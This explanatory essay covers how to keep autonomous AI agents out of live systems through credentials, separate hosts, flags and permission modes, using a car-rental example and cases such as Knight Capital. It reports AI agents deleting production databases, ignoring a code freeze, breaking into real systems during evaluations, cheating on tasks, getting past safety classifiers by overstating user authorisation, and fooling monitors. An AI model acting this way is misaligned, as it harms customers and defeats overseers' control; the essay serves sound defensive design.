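# Keeping autonomous agents out of live systems through API and interface design

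## What separates a test environment from a live system

An autonomous agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, with little or no human review of each step. Software firms use agents to write code, repair configuration and clean up data, and they usually want agents to work first in a test environment, a copy or imitation that can break without harming the real system. The live system, or production, is the real system that users, money or records depend on. The environment boundary is whatever is meant to keep actions intended for the test environment from reaching the live system. It can be a sentence in the agent's instructions, a setting, a key, a separate network or a tool that lacks the dangerous function. What happens when the agent makes a mistake depends heavily on which of these is used.

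A hypothetical car-hire firm keeps its bookings in a live database and also runs a staging database, the test environment closest to the live system. The firm filled staging by copying the live bookings one night, so most record numbers exist in both databases. A developer has since overwritten booking 4471 in staging with a made-up customer. In the live database, 4471 still belongs to a family who will collect a car on Saturday. The developer now asks an agent to delete test record 4471.

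### The path of a request

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete anything itself. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out its tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer first supplies a schema for each tool that describes what the tool does and what arguments it takes. To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and a set of arguments. The harness runs the operation and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model responds without a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop in five steps.

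For the car-hire firm, the model's contribution might be no more than the tool name `delete_booking` and the number 4471. The harness turns this into a request to the firm's API, the interface through which other programs use the booking service:

```
DELETE /bookings/4471?test_mode=true
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer k_7f3
```

The first line of the request contains the operation, the record and a configuration flag, which is a setting that selects test or live behaviour within one shared interface. The second line names the host, the network name the request is sent to. The third contains the credential, a key or token that proves what the request is allowed to do. The server checks the key, connects to a database and deletes row 4471 from it. In this design, the flag determines which database the server uses. If the request includes `test_mode=true`, the server connects to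 staging; otherwise it connects to the live database.

According to Anthropic, the model receives a tool's schema and result but never its implementation, so it may have no information about which host the harness calls or whose key it attaches. The server receives three lines of text and none of the conversation that led to them. Some tools bypass the firm's harness. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and one request from the firm's application can trigger several of these operations before a response comes back, so the firm's code has no chance to inspect each one.

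### Five places to tell test from live

The developer can write "work only in staging" in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. This instruction affects only which call the model proposes. The request doesn't include the instruction, so the server can't detect that a call violates it.

A flag does reach the server, but its reliability depends largely on what sets it. If `test_mode` is an argument of the tool, the model has to supply it on every call and may omit it. Having the harness add the flag in code removes that risk. For general reliability, OpenAI likewise advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. A refund tool, for instance, needs no order number argument if the code already has the number. It also matters what the server does when the flag is missing. The car-hire server fails open, because it falls back to the live database.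 It would fail closed if it refused the request instead.

The server could also ignore the flag and use the credential to determine the environment. Suppose the firm issues one key for staging and another for the live database. A request with the staging key then cannot access the family's booking, whatever else the request contains. A credential's scope is the set of operations, resources and environments it permits. If one key's scope covers both databases, the key identifies the caller but not which database the caller meant to use.

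The firm can instead run a second copy of the API under its own host name, such as staging-api.example.com, and connect that copy only to the staging database. The host name in a request then determines whether it goes to the test environment or the live system. A request could still go to the live host by mistake, unless an egress rule (a network rule that decides which outside hosts a machine may contact) stops it from leaving the agent's machine.

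Last, the firm chooses which operations to offer the model. If the only deletion tool is `delete_test_booking`, and it connects only to staging, the model has no call that deletes a live booking. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) distinguishes limiting the tool set, which determines what actions the model can attempt, from the usual guardrail, which checks an action the model has already attempted. The paper's guarantee holds only if the serving software refuses any tool that is not on the list, even if the model calls it by name. A general-purpose tool can also undo the restriction. For example, Anthropic publishes a schema for a tool that runs shell commands, and with a shell the model can write the three lines above itself, using any host it can reach and any key it can find.

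### Stated and enforced boundaries

A stated boundary is a limit that the agent is told about but could still cross, by choice or by mistake. An enforced boundary is a limit that a system outside the model applies regardless of what the model decides. A sentence in the prompt is a stated boundary, and a key that works only in staging is an enforced one. A flag is a stated boundary if the model sets it and an enforced one if the harness does.

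Training alone cannot guarantee that an agent will stay out of a live system. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that training a model never to do something yields only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the context. They imagine an access check that correctly refuses 99% of the time, and they worry about an attacker who looks for the other 1%. Even without an attacker, an agent that makes enough calls can eventually make a wrong choice. If it chose correctly 99% of the time at each of 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one wrong choice would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real errors are probably not independent and a good model may err far less often, so this figure only illustrates how small error rates add up over a long run.

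The harness can enforce restrictions, as can the server or the network. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes permissions in current agent systems as rules that the harness applies at run time, so that developers don't have to put those constraints in prompts. These rules can also be wrong, for example if somebody at the car-hire firm pastes the live key into the staging configuration. But an engineer can read and test that configuration before the agent starts, which isn't possible with the model's next decision.

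Engineers use the word "sandbox" for two unrelated things, so knowing that an agent "ran in a sandbox" does not settle whether it could reach a live system. Companies that sell access to an API often use the word for a test service, an imitation of their live API in which a deletion or a payment has no real effect. People who build agents use it for an isolated runtime, the container or virtual machine in which the agent's code runs. Zhou and colleagues mean an isolated runtime when they describe coding agents that carry out each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, network restrictions and resource quotas. An isolated runtime protects the machine around it, but if it has an open network path and a live key, the agent inside can delete a customer's booking as easily as it could from a laptop. A test service protects customers' records but not the machine the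 agent runs on.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

When the request arrives, the server in the example checks who is asking (authentication) and what they may do (authorization). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds such grants and is accountable for how they are used.

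Authentication succeeds because the key k_7f3 belongs to the developer's maintenance account. Authorization also succeeds, because the account may delete bookings in both databases so that the developer can remove a duplicate when a customer needs it. If the flag is missing, the family lose their car even though both checks passed, because neither check tests whether the developer meant to delete that booking.

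Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. They justified it chiefly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings, but only the boarding agent can also print a passenger list, and only for his own flights. For a car-hire company, the equivalent would be a key that can only delete test records in staging.

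But an agent's job is harder to define than a clerk's. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems with it. The smallest set of permissions for this task lets the agent open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task just before it starts work, in ordinary language that often leaves things out, and a person or a program has to work out the permissions from that.

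The related principle of complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder added that designers should be skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority can change afterwards. Suppose the car-hire API checks every deletion, but an old reporting script connects directly to the live database with a password stored in its configuration file. An agent that finds the password can reach the database without going through the API's checks.

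Agents that work through a browser raise a separate problem of where to put the check. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a rule about clicks and keystrokes is useless because the same click can mean anything. They point to a design that applies its rules to the web requests leaving the browser, since those requests show what the action does, however the agent moved the mouse. In the example, that would be the line containing `DELETE`.

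### The confused deputy

A program that holds authority from two sources and cannot keep them apart can also do harm, even when every request passes its check. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example, which he called "nearly true", from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) had permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored, because it kept usage statistics in one of them. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information.

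Hardy considers having the compiler reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one arrived. The engineers added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but they soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it, so that a program never combines a file name from one source with permission from another.

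Iyer and Babu call language-model agents confused deputies by construction, since they act on instructions that may be ambiguous or hostile. The car-hire agent fits the pattern even without a hostile instruction, because its record number comes from the developer's task and its power to delete comes from a key issued for broader work. The `test_mode` flag resembles Tymshare's first repair, because the caller must declare each time which authority it means to use. A staging-only key is closer to a capability, though the agent must still specify the record.

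### Why agents are harder to contain than colleagues

A firm can use one key for both its test and live environments for years if its staff are careful, partly because they know things that nobody wrote down. At a car-hire firm, for example, everyone may know that the database called `bookings2` is the live one, because the first one broke long ago and nobody renamed anything. An agent has only its prompt, its tool descriptions and whatever files it opens. OpenAI recommends an "intern test" for tools, in which developers consider whether a person could use a function correctly with only what the model received. If not, developers should work out what the person would ask and add the answers to the prompt. This helps less with `bookings2`, because it looks like a spare copy and a newcomer wouldn't think to ask about it.

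Speed also matters because an agent's model receives a refusal as another tool result and can propose a different tool, host or key within seconds. A person who meets a refusal tends to stop or ask a colleague. According to Zhou and colleagues, the usual controls are caps on steps, time and cost, and approval gates where a human confirms consequential actions. Caps limit how long the agent can look for a workaround, but they don't make any particular call safer. Approval gates do help, provided that the person approving the call can see which database it will reach.

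Agents also read far more than a colleague would. Few people would search a whole codebase for passwords to finish a small chore, but an agent routinely opens files and can use any key it finds in them. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, according to the press report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) attributes the agent's move from staging into production to the broad permissions of such tokens.

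There are roughly three positions on how a firm should keep an agent out of its live system. The first is to tell the agent plainly which system is live and rely on a capable model to respect the limit and ask when in doubt. The second is to use one interface for both environments, with a flag or mode that selects between them. The third is to enforce the limit outside the model, through credentials that work in only one environment, separate hosts, closed networks and tools without the dangerous operations. On this view, anything in the prompt helps the agent but does not protect the customer. The three positions differ in strength and in the work they require. For the car-hire firm, the first adds a sentence to the prompt and the second adds a parameter. The third requires a second key, a second host name and someone to maintain them, and it occasionally stops a legitimate job that nobody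 foresaw.

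## The case for telling the agent where the limit lies

A developer at the car-hire firm can add "delete records only in the staging database" to the agent's prompt in under a minute. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that 14 let users write rules for the agent. Most of these rules are written in plain language in a project rule file, such as CLAUDE.md for the coding agent Claude Code, which the agent reads along with its task. The company that makes the model can also train it to respect limits, so that it tends to avoid other people's data even if nobody tells it to. All three methods take the firm little work, and if a written rule is wrong, someone can fix it by editing a sentence.

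### What a written limit can cover

Nobody can list all of an agent's permissions in advance, and Wang and colleagues add that many permission decisions depend on meaning. In their example, an agent proposes to delete all .tmp files in a project directory, and whether that is safe depends on how the user works. A file permission can allow or forbid deletion in that directory, but it can't make an exception for files that somebody still needs. The car-hire firm has the same problem with the rule "leave alone anything that looks like a real customer's booking". Its database has no setting for that, but a capable model can make a fair guess from the name, address and payment history.

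Enforced rules have gaps too. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a research system in which a language model writes formal rules for an agent. Its recall was 70.96%, so it missed nearly 30% of the constraints it should have produced. An instruction such as "if you can't tell whether a record is live, stop and ask" at least applies to cases nobody listed.

The firm probably needs instructions most on other companies' websites. Suppose the agent has to fill in a form on an insurer's site that offers no test version. The firm can't issue a staging key for the insurer's server or set a flag that the server doesn't recognise. It could block the site, but then the agent couldn't do the job. It could filter the browser's outgoing requests, but an engineer would first have to work out which of them submits the form. The instruction "Fill in every field but do not submit" takes one line and still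 applies after the insurer redesigns the page.

A stated boundary can also remain in place after an enforced one fails. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked, yet it concludes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". In one of the four, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real, though Anthropic's later reruns suggest this was partly luck.

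Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, an enforced boundary set by the configuration of the environment. It found that explicit limits in the prompt were among the missing layers, which helps the case for instructions.

The same post has some evidence that training matters. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat to get its reward. In later simulations, where another model made up the result of every tool call, this model tended to break out of its isolated runtime and attack simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. If bad training can make a model this much more likely to cross limits, a developer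 has good reason to think that careful training helps keep a model within them, although the experiment didn't test that.

### How the model uses it

The model computes each output from its whole context, which includes the instruction, the task, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. Its training has made it more likely to follow instructions. A model weighs a limit against its task in the sense that both are text and each shifts the probabilities of the next call. Training changes the model itself, so the effect of training doesn't depend on the prompt, but it too only shifts probabilities.

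Telling a model not to cheat can greatly reduce how often it does. All Things How and Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* both summarise a test in which Anthropic gave models an impossible task and counted how often they cheated. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 45.0% of the time by default and 12.5% of the time when the prompt told it not to. For the older Opus 4.6, the same prompt only reduced the rate from 45.0% to 37.5%. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with as few as 40 attempts per model, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the same prompt affected two models from one company very differently, so a firm that changes models can't assume that its rule file will work as well as before.

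Cheating on a test is also different from deleting a customer's booking. There are reasons to expect trouble with written limits whatever the rates, one being that the author of a rule has to think of everything it should cover. A rule against touching the database `bookings2` doesn't mention the old reporting script that connects to it. A more general rule, "do not affect live data", covers the script but leaves the agent to work out which data is live. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

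The limit can also conflict with the goal. While staging works, the agent can obey the rule and still finish its task. If the staging database is down and the live one responds, the agent may have to break the rule to finish, and the model has been trained hard to finish tasks. It may do so knowingly. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goal, and analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. An agent can also interpret its permission too broadly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a developer's report on its tests of new models, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

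Warnings don't always help when the model misjudges what its action will do. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation on a shared server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model did this in a way that also ended every similar evaluation, including those of other users.

Long runs probably make these problems worse. The developer writes the limit once, at the start. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and by the end of a run that long, the instruction is a few lines among many pages of tool output. Some harnesses summarize old context to make room, and the summary can easily drop the limit but keep the task. A developer can have the harness repeat the limit at intervals, which should help with forgetting but not with a conflict of goals.

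If the model does propose the forbidden call, nothing blocks it, because the harness carries it out and the server accepts the valid key. Wang and colleagues say that relying on natural-language rule files is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That describes the mechanism correctly, though it seems too harsh for a model whose cheating fell by almost three-quarters after one prompt. In July 2025, a Replit agent ignored a stated boundary of this kind, a code freeze, before it deleted a live database.

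### Instructions and claims

In the August post, Anthropic also gives advice on wording prompts to outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it plans to extend this advice beyond evaluations. Every prompt should state what is in and out of scope, including the targets, permitted actions and network limits. It should phrase a limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

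The two sentences are nearly interchangeable while the network is closed, but not when somebody has left it open. The instruction is still correct then, because it never depended on the configuration. The agent has no reason to doubt what it was asked to do, and if it disobeys, anyone who reads the log can see that it broke a rule.

If an agent has been told that it has no internet access and a real web page loads, the claim gives it no guidance on what to do. The agent has to reconcile what it was told with what it sees. It could conclude that the prompt was wrong, or that the page must be part of the simulation and that attacking it harms nobody, even though the page belongs to a real company. All four prompts in the incidents contained a false claim of this kind, and Anthropic says that this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

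Whoever monitors the agent can make the same mistake. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the most serious incident because they too accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

Wording was probably not the whole cause. Anthropic also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and in its reruns, clearer signs of a real network did little to change Mythos 5's behavior. Telling an agent "you should not access the internet" does reveal that access may exist, but an agent with a shell can find this out with one request, so claiming otherwise hides very little.

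For the car-hire firm, "you are connected to the staging database" is a claim, and it becomes false on the day somebody pastes the live key into the wrong file. From then on every real booking looks to the agent like test data. A version that follows Anthropic's advice might be:

```
Delete booking 4471 in the database at staging-db.example.com.
You should not connect to any other database or host.
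You should not change any record except 4471.
If the record seems to belong to a real customer, stop and report it.
```

The last line is adapted from another part of the guidance, where Anthropic wants testers to have the model try to escape its isolated runtime before an evaluation, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic doesn't offer any of this wording as a substitute for isolation. The same list of practices includes a hardened runtime with no internet access by default, a configuration check before every evaluation, and a live monitor that is given the scope and can end the run.

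### How often a trained model still does damage

Anthropic built a test of destructive actions for the Mythos Preview system card. The model has to finish a partly completed task under time pressure, with no human available for guidance. The task is hard to complete without side effects. These conditions are meant to elicit destructive actions that no one has explicitly authorised. The model also fails if it refuses before establishing that there is a real obstacle, or gives up without looking for a safe alternative. To pass, it has to investigate and take prudent steps. Another model writes the tool results, so no real system can be damaged.

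Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of notes on the system card, gives total failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Failure First's *Mythos system card analysis* has the same figures for the last two. The 0.8% matches the sum of Anthropic's two numbers, so in more than half of the failures the model was too cautious. The totals for the older models also mix both kinds of failure, so they don't show how much the rate of destructive actions has fallen. The test also mainly measures training, so it has little bearing on how much a particular sentence in a rule file would add.

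No comparable series of figures seems to exist for later models. Anthropic ran the test on Opus 4.7, but the system cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 don't list it in their contents, though they report on related behaviour in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes reckless and destructive actions as substantially reduced from Opus 4.7. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 mentions occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally. A completion is one output of the model, and a long run contains many, so this percentage can't be compared with a failure rate per run.

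Low failure rates add up over many runs just as they do over many decisions within one run. If each run fails with probability p, n independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.8% and n = 100, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 55%, but the 0.8% includes the timid runs, which delete nothing. At the destructive rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one destructive run in 100 is about 26%. It passes one half at 231 runs and reaches about 95% at 1,000.

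The car-hire firm's failure rate in deployment could differ from these test results. It could be much lower, since Anthropic designed every scenario to tempt the model and most clean-up jobs contain no such temptation. It could also be higher, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of its transcripts, against roughly 1% for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates this awareness, and that graders from the same model family as the model being tested may share its assumptions.

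The rate also depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic cut off recorded coding sessions just before a model did something destructive, then had models choose the next action. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* interprets the results as showing that Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18–25% of these cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%.

Real runs aren't independent either. A firm's runs share a prompt, a configuration and often a task, so a mistake in any of these affects many runs at once. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, four separate runs of the same evaluation all attacked the same real target. For a given average failure rate, this clustering makes both a month with no failures and a month with several more likely than the formula predicts. A better prompt or a better-trained model can lower p, but the number of bookings a failed run can delete still depends on the agent's key.

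## The case for a switch: configuration flags and modes

A developer can use one API for both databases, with a switch between them, instead of relying on a sentence in the agent's prompt.

### Why firms share one interface

The best reason to share an interface is that tests then run the same code that customers use. If the car-hire firm keeps a second copy of its API for testing, somebody has to update the copy whenever the live one changes. If nobody has updated the copy since March and the firm began charging for late cancellations in May, an agent can pass every test on the copy and still mishandle its first late cancellation on the live system. With a shared API, the flag has no effect until the server picks a database, after the test request has gone through the same login, argument checks and cancellation rules as a live one.

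A switch also leaves the firm with only one system to patch, monitor and document. A company with two engineers might otherwise have no test environment at all. Going live takes one change, and the agent keeps the same tools and tool descriptions. The model reads those descriptions, so a separate set of live tools could change its behaviour in ways that didn't appear in testing.

The benefits of a test-mode flag shrink with every exception in the code. If a programmer makes the code skip refunds when the flag is on, so that tests don't refund real deposits, the refund code runs for the first time on a real customer's refund.

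When a request is flagged as a dry run, the server checks it against the live database, reports what it would do and stops before changing anything. If the agent sends `dry_run=true` with the deletion of booking 4471, the response might be "would cancel a paid booking, collection on Saturday", which gives the agent a good reason to stop. A staging copy couldn't provide this warning because its customer data is made up.

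A dry run can still miss effects that follow the deletion, such as an email sent by another system, and the data may change before the real request arrives. If a dry-run request loses its flag, it also deletes the data. It's safer to treat every deletion as a dry run unless the request contains something like `apply=true`, because a caller that forgets the argument then only has to send the request again.

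### Who sets the flag and what reads it

Many programs take their setting from an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The car-hire harness might start its deletion tool with `BOOKINGS_ENV=staging`. If the model can only call that tool, it can't change the variable, so the boundary is enforced. If the agent also has a shell, it can put `BOOKINGS_ENV=live` in front of a command to override the value for that command, which makes the boundary only a stated one. Variables can also get lost by accident, because a program passes them to the programs it starts, but a scheduled job or a login on another machine usually begins without them.

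An agent can switch off some read-only modes itself. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can make sessions read-only by default, but a session can switch itself back with one command. The default protects against a careless deletion, but not against an agent that reads the error message and looks up the command. Removing the account's right to delete is stronger, but that is a limit on the credential rather than a mode.

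It also matters whether the client or the server reads the flag. If a tool on the agent's machine reads it and chooses the database connection, an agent with a shell can ignore the tool and connect directly. If the server reads the flag from the request, the agent can't skip that step, but it may have written the request and chosen the flag's value. A harness can set the flag instead, but only on requests that pass through it. The server could also ignore any flag in the request and use a mode that an administrator stored for the account, which is close to giving the agent a separate test key.

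Whoever sets the mode should do so before the run. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a design for regulated software development in which the tool configuration and permissions stay fixed while the agent works. Only the agent's results vary, and they must pass a check before the firm adopts them. They add that a check can come too late if the agent's actions have already had irreversible effects. A deleted booking might be one such effect, so a final check can't replace a mode fixed in advance.

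Even if a flag reaches the API intact, the API can fail to pass it on. Suppose the API hands each cancellation to a background program that refunds the deposit and emails the customer. If the API doesn't include `test_mode`, the agent deletes a made-up booking in staging and the background program sends a real refund. The flag protects the live database, but the programmer who adds it also has to account for every other program that acts on a cancellation.

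Programs can also misread the value. Environment variables are text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a program that doesn't parse the value will go live when given `LIVE=false`. With `TEST_MODE=false`, the same mistake would send live work to the test environment, which is usually less harmful.

### When the flag goes missing

The table below covers four faults in the agent's request to delete booking 4471 in staging. The API ignores parameters it doesn't recognise, as many do, and the agent's key works in both databases.

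| Fault | Server defaults to live | Server defaults to test | Server rejects requests that name no environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag absent | Deletes the family's booking | Deletes the staging record, as intended | Deletes nothing; the agent can add the flag and retry |
| Flag misspelled, as `test_mod=true` | Deletes the family's booking | Deletes the staging record | Deletes nothing; the agent can correct the spelling |
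| Flag dropped by an intermediary | Deletes the family's booking, while the agent's log shows `test_mode=true` | Deletes the staging record | Deletes nothing; retries fail until someone repairs the intermediary |
| Flag changed by the agent to `test_mode=false` | Deletes the family's booking | Deletes the family's booking | Deletes the family's booking |

The server can't distinguish the first three faults, because in each case it receives a request without a flag it recognises. Its default therefore determines whether the request goes to the live database. The default doesn't affect the last fault, because `test_mode=false` is a valid request for the live database.

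Defaulting to test mode protects live data when the agent means to work in staging, but it causes a different error when the caller means to change live data. Suppose the developer wants to remove a duplicate live booking and forgets the flag. The server deletes a staging record and reports success, so the duplicate stays and a car waits on Saturday for a customer who doesn't exist. Rejecting requests that omit the flag avoids both silent errors.

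Firms have a practical reason to treat requests without a flag as live. If a booking API is already in use when a firm adds the flag, every existing program sends requests without it. Rejecting those requests would break the website and the front desk's software. The firm could require the flag only from the agent's account and leave the older programs alone.

Rejection has a weakness specific to agents. After an error such as "test_mode must be true or false", the model picks a value, probably the right one if the task mentions staging. In the third row, though, the server repeatedly refuses a correct request, and the agent may start looking for a way around the API. It would help a little if the error named the missing parameter and included an instruction to report repeated failures, but that instruction would only state a boundary, not enforce it.

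### The reused flag at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for roughly 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a flag in its order software activated a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

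Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg originally counted the shares already bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting step to an earlier part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg.

In 2012, Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg for a new trading programme. The new code was meant to replace the old, so that setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work.

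Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly on 1 August. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its count of filled shares no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In response, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made them run Power Peg as well.

The programs that set the flag did so correctly. The failure occurred because servers handled the same value differently, and a sender could not have detected this from an order. With a shared interface, a firm does not have to maintain two systems, but it must still make sure that every server handles the flag in the same way. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

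However, Knight's flag selected between two functions in live trading, not between test and live systems. The size of the loss also had other causes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but no automatic control stopped trading at that limit. And the router could not detect that something was wrong, whereas an agent reads the result of each call. If the car-hire API's responses named the database they came from, an agent could notice after one deletion that it was in the wrong one, though it is less certain that it would then stop.

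An earlier, smaller loss at Knight is closer to the agent problem. In October 2011, the firm used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC faulted Knight because these changes would prevent only an exact repeat of the problem.

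### Modes in coding agents

Coding agents have their own switches, called modes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for its coding agent Codex. The sandbox mode limits what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting. In the read-only sandbox mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files in its working folder and run routine commands there. A third mode, danger-full-access, removes the restrictions.

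On a developer's own machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox mode. On macOS, for example, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, a system feature that restricts what a program may do. If the model proposes a command that writes outside the permitted folders, macOS blocks the write, regardless of the model's reasoning. Codex also keeps any `.codex` folder in the workspace read-only, so the agent can't loosen its own mode by editing the settings there. An administrator can limit which modes developers may use by listing the permitted ones in a requirements file. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes an example list that omits full access.

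Commands in Codex have no network access by default, so the car-hire agent couldn't reach either database. To get the clean-up done, the developer has to approve network commands one at a time or turn the network on. Codex can restrict an open network to a list of hosts, but only if the developer also turns on the `network_proxy` feature, which is off by default. With the network on, forgetting the proxy lets commands contact any outside host, while turning on the proxy but forgetting the list blocks them from every host.

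Claude Code has six permission modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, they set which actions run without prompting the user, while a separate sandbox and any surrounding container limit what an action can reach. In Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt. The `acceptEdits` mode adds file edits and common file commands. The `plan` mode is for exploring code before changing it, and `auto` lets everything run while a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The `dontAsk` mode runs only tools that someone approved in advance and denies calls that would otherwise prompt the user, so it fails closed when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

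Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode has no effect, so the mode is harder to override than a rule in the prompt. But the mode only requires Claude to ask for approval. Once a user approves a deletion, the request goes to whichever database its flag and key select.

The default matters here as much as it does on the car-hire server. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview that developers had to enable. By September 2026, it was the default starting mode on Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise plans and API keys still started in Manual. A developer on a Team plan who had never chosen a mode could therefore go from approving most actions to approving few by installing an update, though Claude Code shows a notice the first time. The value for Manual mode in the settings file is `default`, which is confusing because a developer who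 sets no value may get auto mode.

Other parts of the design fail closed. If a session is set to use auto mode and it isn't available, Claude Code starts in Manual. It also ignores `bypassPermissions` in a project's own settings files, so a project downloaded from someone else can't switch off the permission prompts.

Most products combine several controls of this kind. Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 16 let users configure the agent's scope, such as the folders, APIs or network ranges it may use, and 15 ask for approval of individual actions. None of them labels data by how far the agent should trust it or has a model check every action against the user's original request, though both approaches are popular in research.

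The survey presents this agreement among vendors as evidence that human control is more reliable than automated checks. The agreement is better evidence of what vendors find practical, since the survey counted features and didn't compare how much damage each one prevents. The data are also from April 2026, and the claim that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe fits Claude Code's newer default less well.

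Wang and colleagues also criticize the popular controls. Scope tends to grow, because users click "always allow" and no product has a principled way to narrow the limits again. The initial limits vary widely, from Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, to Codex, which can run in a container without network access. Approvals wear people out, since a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. The paper compares this to browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users click through without reading. A developer who has just approved 30 deletions in staging will probably approve the next one, even if its flag is missing.

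OpenAI's Codex can use a second agent to review approval requests in the user's place, without widening what the sandbox permits. If the reviewer's answer is unreadable or never arrives, Codex doesn't run the action. But the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, so a deletion that the sandbox permits goes ahead without review. Codex always requires approval for an outside tool if the provider's description marks it as destructive. If the car-hire firm forgets to mark `delete_booking`, that rule doesn't apply to it.

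### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of a ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, investigated and found that the cause was not a slip on a badly designed menu, as people often remember it.

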